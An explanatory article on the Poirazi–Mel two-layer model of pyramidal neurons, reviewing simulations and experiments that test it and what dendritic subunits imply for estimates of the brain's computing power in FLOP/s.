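# The Poirazi–Mel two-layer neuron model in estimates of the brain's computing power

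## The two-layer model of a pyramidal neuron and its first test

The Poirazi–Mel two-layer model is a mathematical description of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex and hippocampus, as a small neural network. The cell's thin dendrites form the first layer of units, and the cell body forms the second. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested the model against a detailed computer simulation of one such neuron. The model has since entered the debate about how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain, and what that implies for when advanced AI will arrive. People in that debate often take the model to mean that a neuron computes as much as a whole network, and hence that estimates which only count synapses are far too low. Whether that follows depends on what the model contains.

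### Neurons, spikes and FLOPs

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, which are branching extensions that run into the cell body. A long fibre, the axon, carries signals from the cell body to other cells. A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron, typically at a dendrite. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon, and at each synapse it can trigger the release of a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this change with one number, the synaptic weight.

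*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the brain's computing power from counts of its neurons and synapses. It gives the human brain around 100 billion neurons, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The brain's operations are usually counted in spikes through synapses, where each arrival of a spike at a synapse counts as one.

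These estimates measure computing power in floating point operations (FLOPs) per second, or FLOP/s. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each stored as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. On the simplest accounting, a spike through a synapse counts as one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the synaptic weight to a running total. The figures describe how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to perform the same tasks as the brain, and they don't assume that the brain itself does floating point arithmetic.

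### From one sum to many

The simple accounting goes naturally with a simple picture of the cell. A point neuron is a model without dendrites. It adds up all its inputs once and passes the total through one nonlinear function:

output = g(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the activity of input j, wⱼ is the weight of its synapse, and g converts the total into an output. If g is a threshold, so that the cell fires only when the total exceeds some value T, the point neuron is a perceptron, one of the oldest units in machine learning. A synapse's location on the cell affects the output only through its weight.

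Dendrites, however, have voltage-dependent channels in their membranes, so they are not passive cables. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* traces the two-layer idea to the finding by Mel and several colleagues that dendrites produce local spikes and have activation thresholds distinct from that of the whole neuron. *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments on neocortical pyramidal cells in which a branch's output grows roughly in proportion to weak stimulation, climbs steeply past a threshold, and then levels off. This curve is loosely S-shaped, and the standard way to model it is with a sigmoid.

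The two-layer model gives each thin branch such a curve. Poirazi and colleagues describe it in words: synapses drive independent sigmoidal subunits, one for each long, thin terminal dendrite, and the outputs of the subunits add up in the main trunk and cell body before a final threshold. In symbols:

firing rate = g(Σᵢ αᵢ s(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ))

Here xⱼ is the activity of input j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its synapse on branch i (zero if there is none). The inner sum is the total weighted input to branch i. Each branch applies a sigmoid, s, to this sum, and a branch together with its s is a dendritic subunit. αᵢ is the weight of branch i's output at the cell body. The trunk and cell body collect the outer sum, which g converts into a firing rate.

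The model differs from a point neuron only because s is nonlinear. If s were a straight line, αᵢ and wᵢⱼ would multiply into a single weight for each input. The formula leaves out where an input sits along its branch, how activity on one branch changes the response of its neighbour, and how earlier activity affects the current response.

### A worked example

Suppose a cell has two branches, every synapse has weight 1, both branches count equally at the cell body, and a branch with n active synapses produces s(n) = 1/(1 + e^(4−n)). (The function is made up for the purpose. It crosses its halfway point at four synapses.)

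If six synapses are active on one branch and none on the other, the cell body receives s(6) + s(0) = 0.88 + 0.02 = 0.90. If three are active on each branch, it receives 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.54. A point neuron with equal weights gives the same output in both cases because it sums all six inputs. The model's preference for clustering depends on how many synapses are active. With twelve active synapses, putting them all on one branch reaches the flat top of the curve and gives 1.02, while putting six on each gives 1.76.

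A point neuron with unequal weights can sometimes separate the clustered case from the scattered one, but there are sets of patterns that no choice of weights can sort. The same two branches provide an example if they hold four groups of three synapses, with A and B on one branch and C and D on the other. Activating A with B, or C with D, puts six active synapses on one branch and yields 0.90. Activating A with C, or B with D, puts three on each branch and yields 0.54. If the cell body fires above 0.7, the cell responds to AB and CD but not to AC or BD.

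A point neuron with threshold T cannot reproduce this behaviour. If a, b, c and d are the total weights of the four groups, responding to AB and CD requires a + b > T and c + d > T, so the four weights must sum to more than 2T. Staying silent for AC and BD requires a + c ≤ T and b + d ≤ T, so the same weights must sum to at most 2T, which contradicts the first requirement. The branches make the neuron sensitive to which inputs are active together, information that is lost in a single sum.

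Whether a real cell works this way at a given moment depends on its input. *The kinetics of multibranch integration on the dendritic arbor* describes two modes. When inputs are spread over many branches, each branch may stay below its own threshold, and the cell behaves much like a point neuron. When inputs cluster on one or a few branches, they trigger the local nonlinearity, and the two-layer description applies.

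### The 2003 simulation

Carlsmith notes that experimenters cannot stimulate or record from all of a living neuron's synapses at once, so they could not directly measure how a cell responds to arbitrary arrangements of input. Poirazi and colleagues instead used a biophysical model of a pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. Such a model divides the neuron into many small electrical compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and calculates how current flows between them. *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, the model's entry in ModelDB, a public archive of simulation code, lists ten membrane currents and four kinds of receptor, and describes the cell as calibrated on a broad range of measurements from tissue kept alive in a dish.

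The stimuli were patterns of dozens of synapses, activated at high frequency and scattered over the apical dendrites, the tree that rises from the top of the cell body. The simulation gave a firing rate for each pattern, and the test was whether a formula with one sigmoidal subunit for each of the several dozen terminal dendrites could predict that rate. Carlsmith reports that the two-layer network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Variance explained is the share of the variation in firing rate across patterns that the predictions reproduce. The 2003 paper describes the set of patterns as "extremely varied, spatially heterogeneous".

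Adding subunits cut the variation left unexplained by the single-layer model by two thirds, from 18% to 6%, which is a large improvement for such a small change to the formula. But the single layer had already explained 82% of the variation, even though the cell's dendrites were full of active channels. That counts against reading the 2003 result as evidence that point neurons are hopeless as models.

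The gap of twelve percentage points also depends on the input patterns. If they differ mainly in how many synapses are active, any model that counts active synapses will score well. If every pattern had exactly six active synapses, as in the worked example, a point neuron with equal weights would explain none of the variance and the two-layer model all of it. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, cite earlier work in which a linear treatment of spike counts explained about 80% of the variance in mean firing rate. They warn that the inputs in that work arrived at constant rates, which may make the nonlinear part look smaller than it is. The gap could therefore be wider or narrower for other kinds of input, and the simulation alone cannot show which kind a working brain supplies.

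The more important restriction is that the formula predicted only an average firing rate. Two responses with the same number of spikes count as identical even if the spikes come at different times, so a formula can score 94% on this measure without correctly predicting when any spike occurs. Poirazi and colleagues included this restriction in their conclusion that the two-layer network may be a useful abstraction "insofar as the neural code is mediated by average firing rate". Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the neural code relies on average rates. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not in all.

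The cell was itself a model, so the 94% measures agreement between a simple description and a complicated one. Any mistake in the channels or receptors of the simulated dendrites carries over into the subunits. The first support from real tissue came a year later, when Polsky, Mel and Schiller stimulated pairs of sites on rat neurons (*Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, 2004).

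### Responses below the firing threshold

The same three authors published a companion paper in 2003, *Arithmetic of subthreshold synaptic summation in a model CA1 pyramidal cell*, using the same simulated neuron. They kept the input too weak to make the cell fire and measured the small voltage changes that synapses produce, known as excitatory postsynaptic potentials. They activated two inputs separately and then together, and checked whether the joint response equaled the sum of the separate ones.

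According to the ModelDB summary, they varied how they measured the response (its peak or its mean), how they delivered the input (a single shock or a train at 50 pulses a second), and whether the paired inputs shared a branch. A sum of nonlinear subunit responses, with the subunits corresponding to branches, fit the results best. This is separate evidence for the inner part of the formula because it doesn't depend on the spiking mechanism. With firing rates alone, the threshold at the cell body might have produced some of the apparent structure.

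The companion paper also attributed the disagreement among earlier experiments to apparently harmless design choices that can change the result. The made-up function from the worked example shows one way this can happen. If a branch's response is measured as its rise above the resting value of 0.02, two inputs of two synapses each, on the same branch, produce 0.10 apiece and 0.48 together, more than twice what addition predicts. Two inputs of four synapses each produce 0.48 apiece and 0.96 together, exactly what addition predicts. Two inputs of six synapses each produce 0.86 apiece but only 0.98 together. An experimenter who tried only the middle strength would correctly measure a linear sum but wrongly conclude that the branch always sums its inputs linearly.

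### What a second layer does for memory

Interest in dendritic subunits predates the 2003 test, and much of it concerned memory. *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration* (Poirazi and Mel, 1999), the forerunner of a longer 2001 paper, compared two model cells of the same size. One added up inputs across the whole cell and applied a single threshold, while the other applied a threshold to each branch separately and then added up the branch outputs. Poirazi and Mel calculated that, for a neuron of realistic size, the branched cell's capacity could exceed the linear cell's by more than a factor of ten. When they trained both kinds of cell to sort random patterns into two classes, they readily achieved the predicted gains. Cells with a relatively large number of relatively small subunits gained the most.

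A small example helps explain both findings. Suppose a cell has twelve inputs, each with one synapse of equal weight. If the cell is a point neuron, moving a synapse changes nothing, so only one distinct cell is possible. With four branches of three synapses each, there are 15,400 ways to group the inputs, and any two groupings respond differently to some pattern. A learning process can choose among them without changing any weights. Two branches of six allow only 462 groupings, three of four allow 5,775, and six of two allow 10,395. One branch of twelve or twelve branches of one allows only one grouping, and the cell is then equivalent to a point neuron. So subunits should be small and numerous, but not so small that inputs no longer share them.

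Lauditi and colleagues asked how much of the advantage remains when the model is more biologically realistic. In their version, no input reaches more than one branch, and every branch has the same fixed influence on the cell body. Physicists call this a tree committee machine. The main biological constraint is that all the weights the cell learns must be zero or positive, because an excitatory synapse cannot become inhibitory. Inhibition enters only through two thresholds, one on the branches and one at the cell body. The branch function is linear at first, then steep, then flat, to match the experimental measurements.

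Capacity here is defined by a memorisation task. A cell with N synapses must learn P random on-off patterns, each with a randomly assigned answer, fire or stay silent. When N is large, some set of weights almost certainly gets every answer right if the ratio of P to N is below a critical value, and almost certainly none does if it is above. For a one-layer neuron with non-negative weights, and with half the inputs and half the answers "on", the critical ratio is exactly 1, so a thousand synapses can hold about a thousand random associations.

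Nonlinear branches raise the ratio above 1, by an amount that depends strongly on their threshold. When the threshold is near zero, input to the branches stays within the straight part of the curve, and the capacity falls back to that of the one-layer neuron. A higher threshold spreads the input into the steep and flat parts, where the nonlinearity can have an effect. However, the calculation gives only an upper bound and assumes an unlimited number of branches. Lauditi and colleagues expect a cell with 30 to 100 branches to fall far below the largest values on their curves.

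Their simulations are the better guide to what a cell could learn. They trained a neuron with 999 synapses on 27 branches by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning, setting any negative weights to zero. It learned more associations than the one-layer limit allows, though fewer than the theory permits, and the shortfall grew with the threshold of the branches. On a task that both kinds of neuron could learn, it also took fewer training steps than a linear neuron with the same number of synapses. Since the number of synapses was equal, the whole gain came from the branches. The gain was in how much the cell can learn, which is a different quantity from the number of operations needed to run it after training.

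The branched neuron also did better on simple image problems, such as telling odd from even handwritten digits or birds from ships. On a harder problem, sorting ten kinds of colour photograph into two arbitrary groups, it was wrong about 40% of the time, not far from guessing.

The theory predicts that a neuron storing as much as it can should leave many of its potential synapses at zero weight, exactly half in the one-layer neuron and more in the branched one. Lauditi and colleagues compared this with recordings from rat cortex, where only about 12% of possible connections between pyramidal cells were present, which would mean 88% at zero. The branched model could not reach 88% unless it was also required to be robust to noise. They settled on 76% as a compromise, and at that value the predicted spread of synaptic strengths matched the recorded one well.

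## How well two layers describe real and simulated neurons

### Pairs of inputs in slices of rat cortex

In *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, Polsky, Mel and Schiller looked for evidence for the two-layer model in living slices of neocortex from young rats. They recorded the voltage at the cell bodies of layer 5 pyramidal neurons, large cells deep in the cortex, and placed two fine electrodes beside the thin dendrites. As in the companion paper of 2003, the test was whether the joint response to two inputs equalled the sum of the separate responses.

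If the two-layer model is right, inputs to the same branch should combine along an S-shaped curve, while inputs to different branches should add linearly.

When the electrodes were 20 to 40 micrometres apart on one branch, weak inputs summed linearly. Once the joint response reached about 3.3 millivolts at the cell body, it was more than twice the sum of the separate responses, and with still stronger stimulation it fell slightly below the sum. In 14 experiments on 13 neurons, inputs to different branches added almost linearly across nearly the whole range. A model that sums all the inputs and then applies a single nonlinearity to the total cannot produce both patterns.

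The boost came mostly from NMDA receptors, channels that pass much current only when they have bound the transmitter glutamate and the voltage around them has already risen. One active synapse therefore makes its neighbours more effective. A drug that blocks these receptors abolished the boost in seven of ten neurons and reduced it by about 80% in the other three.

The subunits differed slightly from those in the 2003 formula. Two inputs on the same branch summed linearly if they were more than about 80 micrometres apart, and thin dendrites are often hundreds of micrometres long. Polsky and colleagues therefore proposed a sliding window a few tens of micrometres long instead of one fixed unit per branch. On that view, a branch can hold several overlapping subunits, so nobody can determine the number of hidden units from the cell's anatomy.

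A neuron in a slice has also lost most of its normal input. Polsky and colleagues kept the cells below their firing threshold and never stimulated more than two branches at once. In a living brain, thousands of active synapses across the whole tree, inhibition and the cell's own spikes could each change the size of the subunits. Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, treat the independence of branches as unsettled. Early slice and modelling work suggested that branches are highly independent, but recordings in living animals have found isolated dendritic events to be much rarer than expected.

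### One nonlinearity under lifelike input

Slice results can be a poor guide to what a cell does under heavier input. Ujfalussy and colleagues simulated several versions of a pyramidal cell from cortical layer 2/3, varying the strength of its NMDA receptors relative to the faster AMPA receptors. When they activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, as in a slice experiment, one version gave more than the sum of the separate responses, another gave roughly the sum, and another gave less. Under fluctuating input to more than 800 synapses, the same versions behaved almost identically. Conversely, two versions that responded alike to the slice protocol responded differently to lifelike input, because synapses now fired repeatedly and the receptors in one version became less responsive with use.

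Ujfalussy and colleagues tuned the input to their simulated cell until the voltage in its dendrites resembled recordings from mouse visual cortex. They then removed the spiking mechanism and fitted a series of simpler models to the voltage at the cell body. The simplest model passed each input through a filter that spread its effect over time, added up the results, and applied at most one nonlinearity to the total. It explained about 90% of the variance. Dividing the dendritic tree into as many as 23 subunits in six layers raised this only to 91.5%.

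They also varied how synchronous, fast and clustered the inputs were. A linear model always explained at least 80%, and extra layers never added more than about two percentage points. For a simulated CA1 cell, the type used in the 2003 study, one sum with one nonlinearity explained over 90%, and a two-layer model with five subunits explained over 95%. So a second layer helps in that cell, but by less than in the 2003 test, where the figure for firing rates rose from 82% to 94%.

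The active channels in the dendrites still affected the neuron's response. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them, the best-fitting filters gave excitatory inputs smaller and shorter effects. A single sum could reproduce most of the channels' effect by adjusting the weight and duration of each input.

Ujfalussy and colleagues improved their model more by adding a second time scale than by going from one subunit to 23. They sent every input through two parallel channels, each with its own filter and nonlinearity. In a simplified version with four active dendrites, the fast channel integrated excitation over about 6 milliseconds and the slow one over about 26. The fast channel behaved like AMPA receptors, and the slow one like NMDA receptors and inhibition.

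Dendritic subunits may matter more than the 90% suggests. The extra subunits mainly improved predictions of large rises in voltage. These rises are rare, so they contribute little to the average score, but they are when an intact cell would fire.

Häusler (2024), in *Correlations reveal the hierarchical organization of biological networks with latent variables*, also found fewer subunits than branches, this time in the CA1 model from 2003. Häusler drove all the terminal branches at once and recorded the voltage at 26 places in the apical dendrites below the tuft, the branches at the far end of the apical tree. The correlations between these places fitted one large, roughly linear unit and two nonlinear ones. The linear unit was only an approximation, since the statistical test rejected it given enough data. The test was too weak to support any conclusion about the tuft.

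### Feedback in the tuft

The tuft is where the two-layer model has most trouble. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, used the same simulated CA1 cell. They gave two branches a brief, simultaneous input and averaged the voltage at the cell body over the next 50 milliseconds, keeping it below the firing threshold. For two branches the two-layer model is

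r = f₃(f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two inputs, f₁ and f₂ are the branch nonlinearities, f₃ is the final nonlinearity and r is the response.

Testing this formula normally requires knowing f₃, which is hard to measure for the tuft. Eberhardt and colleagues avoided this by looking for combinations of inputs that give the same response. If an experimenter raises s₁ and lowers s₂ until r returns to its old value, then f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) must also have returned to its old value, for any f₃ that always rises. Two curves of constant response are enough to recover f₁ and f₂, and a third can be used to test them.

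For pairs of branches nearer the cell body, the error on the third curve was always below 4% of the variance used for fitting. For most pairs in the tuft it was above 25%. The branches there were not independent, and Eberhardt and colleagues repaired the model by letting the response act back on the inputs:

r = f₃(f₁(s₁ + g₁(r)) + f₂(s₂ + g₂(r)))

Here g₁ and g₂ are the feedback terms. They were almost always positive, so activity elsewhere in the cell made a branch easier to trigger. Adding them alone brought the error below 4% for more than 72% of pairs within the tuft, and for more than 91% of pairs with one branch in the tuft and one nearer the cell body. Most of the remaining pairs also needed feedback that rescaled the inputs. When Eberhardt and colleagues blocked the tuft's voltage-gated calcium channels, the plain two-layer model worked almost as well as it could, which suggests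 that calcium currents cause the feedback.

They then tested a representative set of the same branches in pairs, stimulating ten synapses on each branch with irregular trains of pulses for half a second. This time the models had to predict only the cell's average firing rate. The plain two-layer model was now good enough, even in the tuft, but the point neuron still failed.

### Predicting spikes to the millisecond

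David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London set a much harder target in a study published in *Neuron* in 2021. They trained artificial networks to reproduce the spikes of a biophysical model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell. *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes their data. The simulated cell has 639 synaptic sites, 377 on the apical dendrites and 262 on the basal ones, which spread from the base of the cell body. Each site has an excitatory and an inhibitory channel, making 1,278 inputs, recorded in 1-millisecond steps.

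The networks were temporal convolutional, meaning they calculate the output at each moment from a stretch of recent input. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, Beniaguev and colleagues used up to 256 units per layer and added layers until they reached 99% accuracy at the millisecond level. That took five to eight layers and, in most cases, about 1,000 units.

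The 99% is an AUC (area under the curve), not the share of spikes the network predicted. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) gives the criterion as an AUC of 0.991. This is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. The test is demanding, but a network can score high and still make mistakes because silent milliseconds are so common. If a cell fires once a second and a network wrongly flags 1% of the silent milliseconds, it raises about ten false alarms for every real spike.

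Makarov and colleagues report that when Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. With its output layer, that network has two layers in the sense of the 2003 model, though it also had to handle timing. The extra depth was therefore needed largely because of the same receptors that produced the S-shaped summation in rat slices. An NMDA receptor's current lasts for tens of milliseconds and depends on the local voltage, which depends on earlier input. A fixed curve for each branch captures the threshold this creates but not the effect of earlier input.

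London told Quanta Magazine that the relation between a network's depth and its complexity is not obvious, and that a single, vastly wider layer might eventually work as well. One kind of network needed five to eight layers after a long search, which gives an upper limit on the depth required but little information about the minimum. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay noted that the study compared one model with another. A real neuron could be more complicated than the simulation, in which case even the upper limit might be too low.

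### Rates, voltages and spike times

These findings are compatible because the models were predicting different things. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes in half a second and a model predicts ten spikes, each 5 milliseconds late. The model has the firing rate right, but at a resolution of 1 millisecond it has missed every spike and added ten false ones. A model of rates can therefore leave out most of the cell's recent history. Predicting voltage at the cell body is somewhere between predicting rates and predicting spike times in difficulty. A model has to follow the voltage from moment to moment, but small errors matter little unless the cell is close to its threshold, where they can determine whether it fires.

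How well two layers describe a neuron also depends on the input, since clustered pulses engage the branch nonlinearities more than scattered pulses do. Cells also differ from one another, as do parts of the same cell, as the calcium currents in the tuft show.

The comparison by Eberhardt and colleagues is the most useful one here because they used the same simulated cell and still reached opposite conclusions about the two-layer model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of output, because the inputs also differed. The brief inputs were simultaneous and too weak to cause spikes, while the trains for the rate test were unsynchronised and made the cell fire. They think either difference could have contributed to the opposite results.

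How accurate a neuron model needs to be depends on how other neurons use the spikes. In the rat hippocampus, the timing of spikes relative to a slow rhythm carries information about the animal's location, so a model that predicted only firing rates would miss some of that information. This doesn't mean that a model must predict every cell's spikes to the millisecond.

### Smaller networks for the same simulated cell

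The size of the 2021 network turned out to depend heavily on its design. A convolutional network carries nothing forward from one moment to the next, so it has to work out the cell's present state from the record of recent inputs each time. Spieler and colleagues gave their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron an explicit memory instead. Leaving out a scaling constant, each of its memory units follows the rule

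m(t) = κ m(t−1) + (1 − κ) h(t)

Here m(t) is the value of the memory at time t, and h(t) is a proposed new value. A network with one hidden layer calculates h(t) from the current input and all the old memories. The constant κ sets how fast the memory fades. With a time scale of 25 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, κ is about 0.96, so a memory loses roughly 4% of its value at each step. A weighted sum of the memories gives the probability of a spike.

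On the same data and at the same threshold of 0.991, the convolutional network needed about 10 million trainable parameters (the weights and other numbers adjusted in training). An LSTM, a standard network with memory, needed 266,000, and the ELM neuron needed about 53,000. Spieler and colleagues then summed neighbouring inputs into branches before the hidden layer, which cut the ELM neuron's parameters to 8,104. The smallest version they report had 5,329, nearly 1,900 times fewer than the convolutional network.

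That smallest version is close to the two-layer model. It has 45 overlapping branches, one hidden layer and 15 memory units. Simple addition within each branch was good enough, which fits the idea that a branch sums its inputs. But each hidden unit can combine several branches, whereas the 2003 formula gives each branch its own curve and has no memory. Accurate predictions required 10 to 20 memory units, and accuracy fell markedly without the hidden layer. The most useful time scale was around 25 milliseconds, close to that of the slow channel Ujfalussy and colleagues found in a different cell.

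So the need for five to eight layers is weak evidence that a neuron is a deep network. It is better read as a sign that predicting spike times takes a nonlinear combination of branches and a memory of the last few tens of milliseconds. However, the small version depends on correct information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and performs worse if that information is wrong. It also imitates a simulated neuron rather than a real one.

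*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) provides similar evidence for a CA1 cell. It modeled the cell body as a single compartment and used a small learned network in place of the current from the dendrites. This closely matched the voltage at the cell body of a fully detailed model.

### Human neurons

Most of these tests used simulated rodent cells, and human neurons may be harder to simplify. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review simulations in which a human layer 2/3 cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (local spikes driven by NMDA receptors) at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. In the two-layer model, this means the human cell has more subunits. They also describe recordings from human tissue that do not fit the model. Some apical dendrites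 produced calcium spikes that were largest when the input just reached threshold and shrank as it grew stronger. Such a branch can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A sigmoid subunit with excitatory inputs cannot do this because its output always rises with its input.

Ido Aizenbud and colleagues compared the species more systematically, first in the preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* and then in a journal article in 2026. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, as PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* recounts, and trained the same size of convolutional network to imitate each one. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the cell. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page that hosts the trained networks, gives the formula for their Functional Complexity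 Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

Each network had three layers of 128 units. An AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1, and 0.99 gives 0.5. Human cells scored significantly higher than rat cells, mainly because of the area and branching of their dendrites and the density and steeper response of their NMDA receptors.

The index ranks cells by how hard they are for one type of network to imitate, not by the size of the smallest model that would work. Changing the network design cut the parameters needed for the rat layer 5 cell from millions to thousands, so some of the difficulty with human cells may also come from the convolutional network. Fitting ELM neurons to the same 24 cells would be a good test of this.

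Imitating a cell closely is also a different problem from choosing how complex the units of a useful network should be. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trained networks of ELM neurons to add spoken digits and to predict text one character at a time. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks did badly if they had many very simple neurons or only a few very complex ones. On the text task, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, the best network had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each.

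## What dendritic subunits add to an estimate of the brain's computation

A neuron that can compute a lot may still take little computation to model. The branched neuron that Lauditi and colleagues trained could learn more than a point neuron with as many synapses, yet running it takes only a few extra operations per branch. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large-scale simulations of the brain, gives another example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019). His models of attention need more neurons than seems biologically realistic, and certain nonlinearities in the dendrites would greatly reduce that number. Treating each neuron as a simple two-layer network might only double the computation, so someone designing a network could use fewer neurons and need less computation overall. An estimate that starts from the number of neurons in a real brain would include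 the doubling but no reduction in neurons, because that number is already fixed.

Conversely, imitating a system can take a lot of computation even if the system itself computes little. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. He also applies the usual method of estimating the brain's computation to a V100, a graphics processor. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

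Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing what a neuron can compute by teaching a living layer 5 cell a task that their deep network could learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that neurons do more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

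### The baseline without dendrites

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model ordinary signals between neurons, the changes involved in learning, and other kinds of signalling, such as those of the brain's non-neuronal cells. Processes inside a cell, including those in its dendrites, count only through their effect on the signals that the cell sends to others.

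He multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Many older estimates assume much higher firing rates, often around 100 per second. He prefers low rates mainly because spikes use a lot of energy, and the brain could not supply enough for many more. He then assigns 1 to 100 FLOPs to each spike through a synapse. The low end covers a single addition, and the high end leaves some room above a published estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect changes over time. The total for synapses is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

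The other part of ordinary signalling is the firing decision, meaning the calculation that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes. Carlsmith takes three models as reference points and multiplies each by 10¹¹ neurons:

- A ReLU, the simple function in many artificial networks that replaces negative totals with zero, costs about 10¹³ FLOP/s if the computer applies it every 10 milliseconds.
- Izhikevich's spiking model, which consists of two equations, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
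- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels of a cell treated as one compartment, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Joe Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within another 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, and that the remaining mechanisms add little. His overall range therefore stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

None of these three firing models has dendrites. The range can still cover dendritic subunits because Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the task requires, so some of the computation budgeted for it could go to the subunits instead. How much they would use depends on how many there are and how often a computer must update them.

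### Why a tree limits the cost

Carlsmith cites the 2003 study twice, both times in support of low figures. He first lists its model among those that have predicted the behaviour of neurons with some success, though he adds that such tests are often weak evidence about neurons in a living brain. He also cites it, with three later models, as an example of the kind of dendritic computation assumed in an argument by Dario Amodei, then another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

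Amodei first observes that many forms of dendritic computation amount to nonlinear functions of partial sums, as in the two-layer model. Dendrites form a tree, so signals merge but never split on their way to the cell body. If 1,000 inputs end up as one signal, there can be at most 999 merging points, because each one reduces the number of separate signals by at least one. With one nonlinearity per merging point, there are fewer nonlinearities than inputs. So if each nonlinearity takes little computation, the dendrites cannot add much to the computation needed to sum the inputs.

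Carlsmith considers a neuron with 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinearity. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinearity, or 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are divided equally among ten subunits, the subunits need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs. The cell body needs 20 more, for ten additions and one nonlinearity, which brings the total to 1,120. This is 11% more than the point neuron needs, or 11 extra FLOPs per subunit.

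In the extreme case, every input has its own subunit. Each input then takes 11 FLOPs rather than 1, so Carlsmith puts the upper limit at about 11 times the computation of the point neuron. (Counting the extra additions at the cell body makes it just under 12.) This limit depends mostly on the number of FLOPs assumed for each nonlinearity. Ten is high for a ReLU but about right for the sigmoid in the 2003 formula, which needs an exponential, an addition and a division.

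Real neurons may be far below this ceiling. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled Bartlett Mel estimating that around five subunits would be enough. The 2003 model has several dozen, but Ujfalussy and colleagues also used five for their simulated CA1 cell.

The argument depends on each subunit receiving only its own share of the inputs. If ten subunits each summed all 1,000 inputs, as units in an ordinary artificial network do, the computation would rise to 10,120 FLOPs. Carlsmith thinks such wiring is a poor fit to a dendritic tree. Feedback is harder to dismiss, because in the tuft model of Eberhardt and colleagues the cell's response appears on both sides of the equation. A computer may therefore have to guess the response, calculate a new value and repeat until the two agree. Five rounds would take about five times as many FLOPs as one. Carlsmith acknowledges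 that feedback complicates the picture, but he still expects the tree to limit communication between branches.

Several of the experts he interviewed found the argument persuasive. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist, was sceptical of relying on how little computation it takes to model dendrites as small multi-layer networks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), he also warns that random inputs may make neurons look easier to model than they are, because there is evidence that inputs in living brains cluster in the way that engages dendritic nonlinearities most strongly. The tree argument does not address this concern, because it only counts the nonlinearities. Experiments must test whether one simple function per branch describes a branch well enough.

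### The cost of updating every millisecond

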